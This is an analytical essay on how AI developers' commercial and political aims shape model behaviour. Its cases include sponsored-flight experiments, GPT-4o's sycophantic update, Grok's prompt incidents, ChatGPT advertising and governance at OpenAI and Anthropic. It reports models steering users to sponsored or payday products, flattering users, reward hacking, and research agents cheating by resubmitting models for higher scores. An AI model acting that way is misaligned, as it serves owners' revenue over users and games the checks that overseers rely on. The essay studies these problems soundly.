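This defence is easy to use, but the customer has to suspect a problem first. It also does little for people in the payday-loan task, who are asking for help and not comparing prices. In that task, the open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named one of the lenders or mentioned payday loans as promotion, even if it was a warning. They estimate that this inflates the figure by less than 2%, but they base the estimate on 30 replies, which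 is too few to establish such a small error.

Their replication also shows how fragile such measurements can be. Their first attempt produced a sponsored-flight rate of 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The model that classified the replies had reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave an answer, and the software recorded every case as unclear.

Commercial influence may be hard to spot in ordinary capability tests. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting chatbots to insert advertisements into their answers lowered performance by only about 2% on some benchmarks. An owner would therefore lose little measured capability by serving advertisers.

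### Creators' ideology

Owners may have political interests as well as commercial ones. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of these political interests in 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in those of the United Nations' six official languages that it supported. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

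Asking models for their opinions produces unstable answers, which this indirect method avoids. It also resembles normal use, since people ask chatbots who Edward Snowden is. Buyl and colleagues labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or nationalisation, and compared the average ratings.

The models differed most along a spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55% of the variation. Chinese models questioned in Chinese rated Hong Kong opposition politicians lower than American models questioned in English did, and rated Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders higher. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

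The paper's title claims more than its method can show. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' beliefs, and they state that they did not aim to identify causes. A company's location affects the text it collects, the people who rate its model's answers and the laws it must obey, and any of these could produce a regional pattern. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, which its owner's ideology alone cannot explain. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the variation may reflect how models grade text rather than what they wrote.

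The American results fit poorly with a simple theory of owners' influence. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, and Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping that doesn't obviously follow the politics of the people who run these companies. Teuken, a German model, offers better support. Its developers had announced that they aimed to reflect European values, so its answers could be compared with a stated aim. Its answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end.

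### Experimenters' instructions and owners' choices

In the training and sponsorship experiments, the researchers decided what to reward and what to put in the prompt. The results show how models behave if an owner makes such a decision, but not how many owners would make it or whether an owner would reverse it after seeing the harm.

A laboratory trial is also a single encounter, so no customer stops using the service after overpaying and no journalist compares the fares. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on users having a good experience, so reputation could restrain a real booking site in a way the experiment doesn't test.

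The experiments could also underestimate what a determined company would do. Wu and colleagues used a mild suggestion in a prompt, and El and Zou trained small models once on about a thousand items per task. A large platform could train on its actual sales and test variations on millions of people.

El and Zou encountered one real decision by an owner. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's paid service, the service rejected the job. It had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social-media engagement. The block came at a small cost to OpenAI, but it does not show whether the company acted out of concern for voters, fear of scandal or legal caution.

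Wu and colleagues gave every model equivalent instructions, yet the rate of payday-loan recommendations ranged from almost zero to 100%. A developer's training can therefore limit what a business that rents the model can make it do. If restraint matters here, much of it has to come from the developer, and it can protect customers even when the business itself shows no restraint.

### Size, generation and reasoning

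If social alignment does not grow with compute, larger models will not automatically treat people better. This is hard to test because many measures of safety partly measure ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. For example, a model that knows more facts repeats fewer popular errors, so it does better on tests of truthfulness without being any more honest. On tests of hazardous knowledge, safety scores fell as capability rose, because more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

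Their findings make it unwise to treat a rising safety score as evidence that scale produces good conduct, though they don't rule out that it sometimes does. A model that understands a situation better may foresee harms that a weaker model would miss, and the public benefits from that even if the cause is only greater competence.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. It made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. These values fitted larger models' choices better, meaning that their preferences were more consistent. But some models had objectionable preferences, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country. Retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias. However, forced choices between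 hypothetical outcomes may not predict what a model does when it has a task to complete.

The more recent sponsorship experiments compared models' actual behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that customers fared much better with larger models in the Claude and Gemini families and modestly better in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger models favoured the company more, especially with well-off customers. Newer open-weight models could also treat poor customers worse. When customers had already chosen another airline, Llama-4 Maverick with step-by-step reasoning pushed a sponsored flight on 53% of poor customers and 31% of well-off ones.

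If scale alone made models protect users, all seven families should have moved in the same direction. They did not, which fits the proposition fairly well. The comparison has serious limits, however. The larger models in this study were often also newer, so additional safety work could explain the improvement in three families. In the other four, larger models may have been better at noticing what the company wanted. The people at risk were also all customers, and protecting outsiders' interests is the harder test.

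Spending more compute while a model is answering did not help consistently either. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for poor customers by 9 points, though that change was within the margin of error. When students asked for help with a mathematics problem, every model solved it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also promoted a sponsored study service in 74% of its answers with reasoning, compared with 13% without.

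A study published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* finds that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

Some problems of direct alignment may also get harder as models become more capable. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, becomes harder to reduce. It also admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. As the developer, Anthropic has better evidence than outsiders, but its claim about reward hacking is a judgement from experience, not a controlled comparison.

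### Using compute to repair alignment failures

The strongest evidence that compute can produce alignment comes from research on AI agents that do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed human researchers at working out how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

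The most extensive test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of failure in smaller open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. They could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

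Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each of these, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven progress. Closing 90% of one gap and 40% of another gives 60%, and making no progress on one benchmark gives zero, whatever the progress on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

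The agents succeeded in addressing all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never optimised for, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that uses longer adversarial conversations. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to other tests, so the breadth of the target mattered.

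For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

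The agents' cost is the part of the result most relevant to owners. Each agent used about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the graphics processors. Those fees are less than the $1,200 one human researcher would earn for eight hours at the study's rate.

In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Repairing one failure can worsen another, so the agents tackled all ten failures together. After about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some training with alignment-relevant data.

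These results make it hard to maintain the strong form of the proposition, that compute cannot improve alignment. More automated searching found better repairs for failures that someone has defined and can measure. A weaker form is still tenable, because the improvement came from deliberately using compute for alignment and was not a by-product of making the models more capable.

Several limits apply even to well-defined failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks. They expect alignment to progress more slowly than capability where a failure appears only after days of autonomous work, because each test then takes much longer. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. An agent that tried harder to cheat might be harder to catch. Automated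 audits can also miss problems, as Anthropic found with its own releases.

### Who chose the ten targets

Chen and colleagues chose the failures themselves, looking for widely studied safety problems that a deployed model might plausibly show. They describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and the agents search for methods. The study comes largely from Anthropic, so a frontier developer's researchers set most of the agenda, and nobody asked the public which failures to repair.

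Many of the targets concern direct alignment. An operator loses out when a model invents facts, hides its uncertainty, exploits a flawed score or obeys instructions an attacker has planted in a document. Other targets also protect people who never used the model, whom it can harm by leaking personal data, stereotyping people, covertly seeking power or giving dangerous help after a jailbreak. The experiment is therefore also evidence about social alignment, for harms the developer already wants to prevent.

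None of the ten tested behaviour that an operator had asked for because it was profitable. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence, comes closest, because flattery can keep customers happy. A direct test of owners' incentives would ask the agents to stop a model from recommending expensive sponsored flights while the booking company continued to encourage those recommendations in its prompt.

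In the earlier example of an owner's private gain, an act earns the owner 10 and does harm of 50, of which the owner bears 2%, or 1. If a repair removes all of the harm and keeps the gain, a purely selfish owner will pay up to 1 for it. At a price of 5, the owner will buy the repair only if it weighs harm to others at least about 8% as heavily as harm to itself. Giving up the act altogether requires a weight of about 18%. Cheaper alignment research lowers the price of the repair, so the public has to rely less on the owner's goodwill.

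But when the gain comes from the harm, any repair reduces the gain. A recommender that stops exploiting outrage may lose the attention that advertisers pay for, however little the retraining costs. Automated research doesn't reduce the 10 that the owner has to give up. The same agents could even help an owner who set sales as their target, since they improve whatever their benchmarks measure.

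## Observed products in which owners' aims shaped the model

Products in everyday use, unlike laboratory experiments, show what owners chose to reward and how they responded once people noticed the results. Four cases have a usable public record: Twitter's ranked feed, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a series of incidents involving the chatbot Grok, and advertising in ChatGPT.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell why a product treats people badly. The owner may intend the behaviour, as when a company tells its chatbot to take a side in a political dispute. The owner may also tolerate behaviour that nobody at the company wanted, because removing it would mean losing revenue or users. Or the behaviour may be a training mistake that the owner would have prevented if anyone had foreseen it.

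Owners who shape a model deliberately tend to leave written instructions. Commercial pressure shows in what a company measures and what it declines to give up, and a mistake usually conflicts with the company's own stated rules. A quick correction alone does not show that the behaviour was a mistake, because a company may also quickly reverse a deliberate choice that has become embarrassing.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter

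In April 2023, the algorithm Twitter (renamed X that July) used to rank tweets closely resembled Mark's recommender in Korinek and Balwit's example. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this feed with a chronological one for 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This comparison matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

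Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological slant, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

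| Outcome | Engagement feed relative to chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

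A standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the algorithm therefore held people's attention with material they said they wanted less, although they slightly preferred its selection overall.

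Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each person's roughly twenty tweets, choosing the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A platform could therefore give its users what they ask for without doing much for the people they enjoy seeing attacked. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

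The audit gives stronger evidence about what people see than about lasting effects on their attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange.

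Commercial pressure is the best-supported explanation. Nothing in the audit suggests that Twitter wanted angry users, and platforms have far more data on clicks than on what people say they value. Outside researchers needed special software and hundreds of volunteers to notice the pattern, because no single user can see how a feed differs from the alternative. Twitter let users switch to the chronological feed, but each user had to do so individually, and switching did not protect people attacked in other users' feeds.

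### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to the reward signals used in training, which are scores that make some kinds of reply more likely than others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

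Training can make a model flatter users even if nobody asks for flattery. As an invented example, suppose a candid reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and further training makes replies like it more common. OpenAI has not published the actual percentages it used. It also thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem.

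Expert testers reported before the release that the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this decision "the wrong call".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that after the release, users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the product each week.

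The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one (Willison, 2025). Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing an honest mistake. Still, OpenAI admits in the longer account that it released the model despite its testers' doubts. Because that admission is damaging, the account is more believable than one that blamed an unforeseeable fault.

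A training mistake explains the flattery well, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The decision to release the update owes more to the company's reliance on user approval. Approval is reasonable to measure, but it also tracks whether customers will return. It can therefore serve both the user and the business until their interests diverge, as Williams and colleagues had found when they trained models on simulated feedback. OpenAI then withdrew the update even though it had been popular in the company's own tests, so it was not indifferent to the harm. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block them.

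### Grok's instructions and its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok as a chatbot on X, where its replies are public. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI gave the same explanation for a second incident in May.

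On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI stated that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had violated company policy by altering Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its normal review.

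The off-topic replies lasted a few hours. xAI reversed the change and promised stricter checks on employees. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

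In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand such prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

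That month, Willison and other users noticed that when they asked the new Grok 4 for its own opinion on a contested subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The instructions Willison could see did not tell it to do so. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, Grok looked up what the company or Musk had said to stay in line with them. The company changed the prompt to stop this.

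These incidents had more than one cause. Somebody wrote the February and May instructions deliberately, but it is not known whether they came from the owner. One protected Musk and the other concerned South Africa, where he grew up, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. If xAI's account is true, an employee could change what Grok told the public without the authority to do so, and the owner's good intentions would not have been enough to prevent this.

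The July instruction was a deliberate but bad way of pursuing a chosen aim, though there is no sign that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The searches for Musk's posts most resemble a training mistake. They are the most troubling of these incidents for anyone who relies on owners' restraint, because Grok apparently leaned towards its owner's views without being instructed to, and restraint would not prevent a tendency that the owner never looked for.

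### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising differs from the other cases because the owner announced its commercial aim in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) set out principles for introducing it. Adverts would be labelled and separate from answers, and would not influence them. The company also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

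OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches adverts to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts, while advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes advertisers competing in a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the least that would still have won. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a separate language model interprets what the user wants and runs the auction.

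This design keeps adverts out of the text that the answering model reads, where they could influence its answers. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose a drug in 48% of cases after reading a labelled advert for it, compared with 35% without the advert. Other companies do expose models to adverts, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that supply AI systems with tools and place adverts in the results the model reads. OpenAI makes an exception when users choose to share an advert with ChatGPT and ask about it, and later chats can draw on that conversation.

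#### Outside checks

SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking these adverts, ran the largest outside check. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the company's researchers entered 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July and received adverts on 12,974 of them. Every advert appeared below the answer. The answer named the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of these cases and cited its website as a source in 3.63%.

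Such low figures make it unlikely that buying an advert routinely leads to a recommendation. They cannot rule out a smaller effect, because SE Ranking did not collect answers from accounts without adverts. Booking.com, for instance, might appear in travel advice whether or not it bought adverts. Users of the free version can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages. Researchers could therefore run a better test by putting the same questions to free accounts with and without adverts and counting how often each brand appears.

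Even that test would miss a change that affected all accounts. For example, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to steer more conversations towards shopping without favouring any particular advertiser, and a count of brand names would not detect it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

#### Growth and the placement rules

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries.

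OpenAI has kept its stated separation of adverts from answers but loosened its rules on where adverts may appear. At launch, it said that adverts could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* found that since April the company has no longer blocked adverts near medical, legal and financial advice by default, although it still bars them from conversations about personal or mental health. The February announcement still contained the original wording in August.

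SE Ranking found adverts on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, which shows that healthcare is now part of the advertising business. Search Engine Journal points out that these were commercial queries, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI broke its rules.

OpenAI may be more tempted to sell adverts in its "dots" assistant than in a box below an answer. Dots suggests things unprompted and can make purchases, so a paid place among its recommendations could be worth more. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company is concentrating on the product before it considers adverts there, and that it does not use information from dots to target adverts elsewhere.

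### Why public cases are a biased sample

These four cases cannot show how often owners' aims distort their products. A case becomes public only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises it as unusual and traces it to the company. Grok's replies met all three conditions within hours because they were absurd and publicly visible. If a chatbot described its owner's critics slightly less warmly in private conversations, nobody might notice.

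Suppose that companies make 100 self-serving changes to their models, of which 10 are glaring and 90 are subtle. Outsiders detect nine of the glaring changes and nine of the subtle ones. If companies then reverse only the nine glaring changes that were detected, they correct half of the known cases but only 9% of all cases. These numbers are made up, but public cases generally make distortions look cruder and corrections look more common than they are.

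Other biases make owners look worse. Journalists closely follow Musk and OpenAI, and when a company quietly decides not to build a harmful feature, the decision never becomes news. All four cases involve American companies, so they leave out models whose content a state regulates. The explanations come mostly from the companies themselves, for whom a mistake is usually the least damaging cause to admit.

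### Market and reputational pressure

The quick corrections are evidence against the claim that the public depends on owners' self-restraint. OpenAI withdrew a popular update within days, and xAI removed offending instructions within hours or days. Neither company needed unusual concern for the public to act, because leaving the problem in place would have embarrassed it and driven users away. In terms of the earlier example, publicity raised the owner's share of the harm.

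Concern for reputation can also restrain owners before any harm occurs. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked adverts inside chatbots. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of its Claude app rose from about 63,000 in January to a high of roughly 225,000 by mid-February. Any Super Bowl commercial might have increased downloads, so the figures do not establish that people were avoiding adverts. But the rise gives OpenAI a selfish reason to keep its answers independent of advertisers, and it suggests that a rival can profit from not showing adverts.

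The corrections were also easy to make. OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o ready to restore, and xAI only had to delete a few lines of text. Twitter, by contrast, would have had to give up some of the time that people spent on its site, which it sold to advertisers. When Milli and colleagues published their audit, engagement was still the main target of ranking across the industry. The cases are therefore the strongest evidence that market pressure corrects harm when the harm is conspicuous and fixing it takes little effort or lost revenue. They are much weaker evidence that it corrects harm that earns money and that users cannot easily see.

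xAI quickly reversed objectionable instructions in February, May and July of the same year, but the earlier corrections did not prevent the later incidents. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May incident, which helped outsiders identify the line behind the July incident but did not stop xAI from adding it. Published prompts also do not show tendencies acquired in training, so users discovered Grok's searches for Musk's posts only by watching what it looked up.

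## The record of developers' self-restraint

A company loses almost nothing by deleting a few lines from a prompt, so doing so is weak evidence of whether its owners will show restraint for the public's sake. Decisions that put revenue, a technical lead or a government contract at risk are better evidence. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to make some of those decisions cautiously, and several of those promises were tested in 2026.

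Some promises depend entirely on the owner's conscience and reputation. Others let someone else overrule the owner, who must then refrain from taking that power away.

### Corporate structures

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show how such companies differ from ordinary ones. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that doubt into account.

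The law therefore lets directors put the public first but gives the public little power to make them do so. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to shareholders on its purpose only every two years, and it can keep the report private. Shareholders can sue if they think the company has struck the wrong balance between profit and public benefit, but people harmed by the company can't sue on these grounds unless they own shares.

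#### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without the employees who supported him.

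A year later OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

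OpenAI's foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. But when the recapitalisation took effect, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. OpenAI accepted these terms under pressure from officials who could have gone to court, which makes them weak evidence of self-restraint.

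#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust without such pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who are meant to be insulated from financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not published the details and that its stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust.

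More details became public when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of share. The trust holds a Class T share, which lets it elect certain directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so public investors, who buy Class A shares with one vote each, cannot outvote them.

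Ortutay shows that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust takes part in nominating the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four directors, which overstates its control over the fourth seat.

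The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent but exempts companies with a controlling holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it uses the exemption to give a founder a say over the seat that could decide a dispute.

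If the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three, the seventh would have the deciding vote. The trust could reject a candidate for that seat but could not appoint its own. Under the 2023 plan it would have chosen three of five directors without anyone's consent, and it now chooses three of seven that way.

The trust has no direct power over management either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can only elect and remove directors, not dismiss the chief executive.

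The founders could also abolish the trust, though according to NPR this takes the agreement of all seven and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A single dissenting founder could save the trust, so its survival depends on the self-restraint of a very small group.

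#### The price of slowing down

The listing increased the amount of money that group could lose by showing restraint. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose over $1 billion on paper, and the average employee about $2 million. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so the causes they support would bear much of the founders' loss.

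Anthropic also has to pay for its compute. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and it made an operating loss.

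Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a delay of some months. It could also rent out spare capacity, as xAI did with Colossus 1. But it can meet its later commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors supply more money. Buying compute on this scale gives an owner more capability but also a strong reason not to slow down.

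The structure does protect restraint from outside investors. Anthropic warns them that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and they cannot vote the founders out for doing so. This gives the founders more freedom than most executives have to put the public first, but it also lets them choose not to. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that the structure leaves shareholders unable to hold the company publicly accountable through activism.

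### Written safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models acquire more dangerous capabilities. It originally included a promise to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but nobody outside the company could enforce that promise.

Version 3.0 removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

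The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for such conditions, because in some of the race models rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory does, so a careful developer that stops may achieve little beyond losing its influence. But under the condition, Anthropic need not pause when the race is close, which is when a pause would hurt it most and the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. It announced the change openly rather than breaking the old promise in secret, but outsiders learned that it could withdraw the promise whenever keeping it became inconvenient.

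### Models held back from release

In April 2026, two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos. The company had found in testing that the model could identify and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use. The original Mythos was still available only to selected partners in November.

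Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the release, but that this happened "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". His explanation fits the condition in the new policy. It is probably incomplete, because AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in cyber ability that April, and Anthropic kept the original Mythos restricted anyway. The company has not disclosed how much it lost in sales by restricting the model. The restriction also protected it from the blame it would have faced if criminals had used the model, so its interest and the public's partly coincided.

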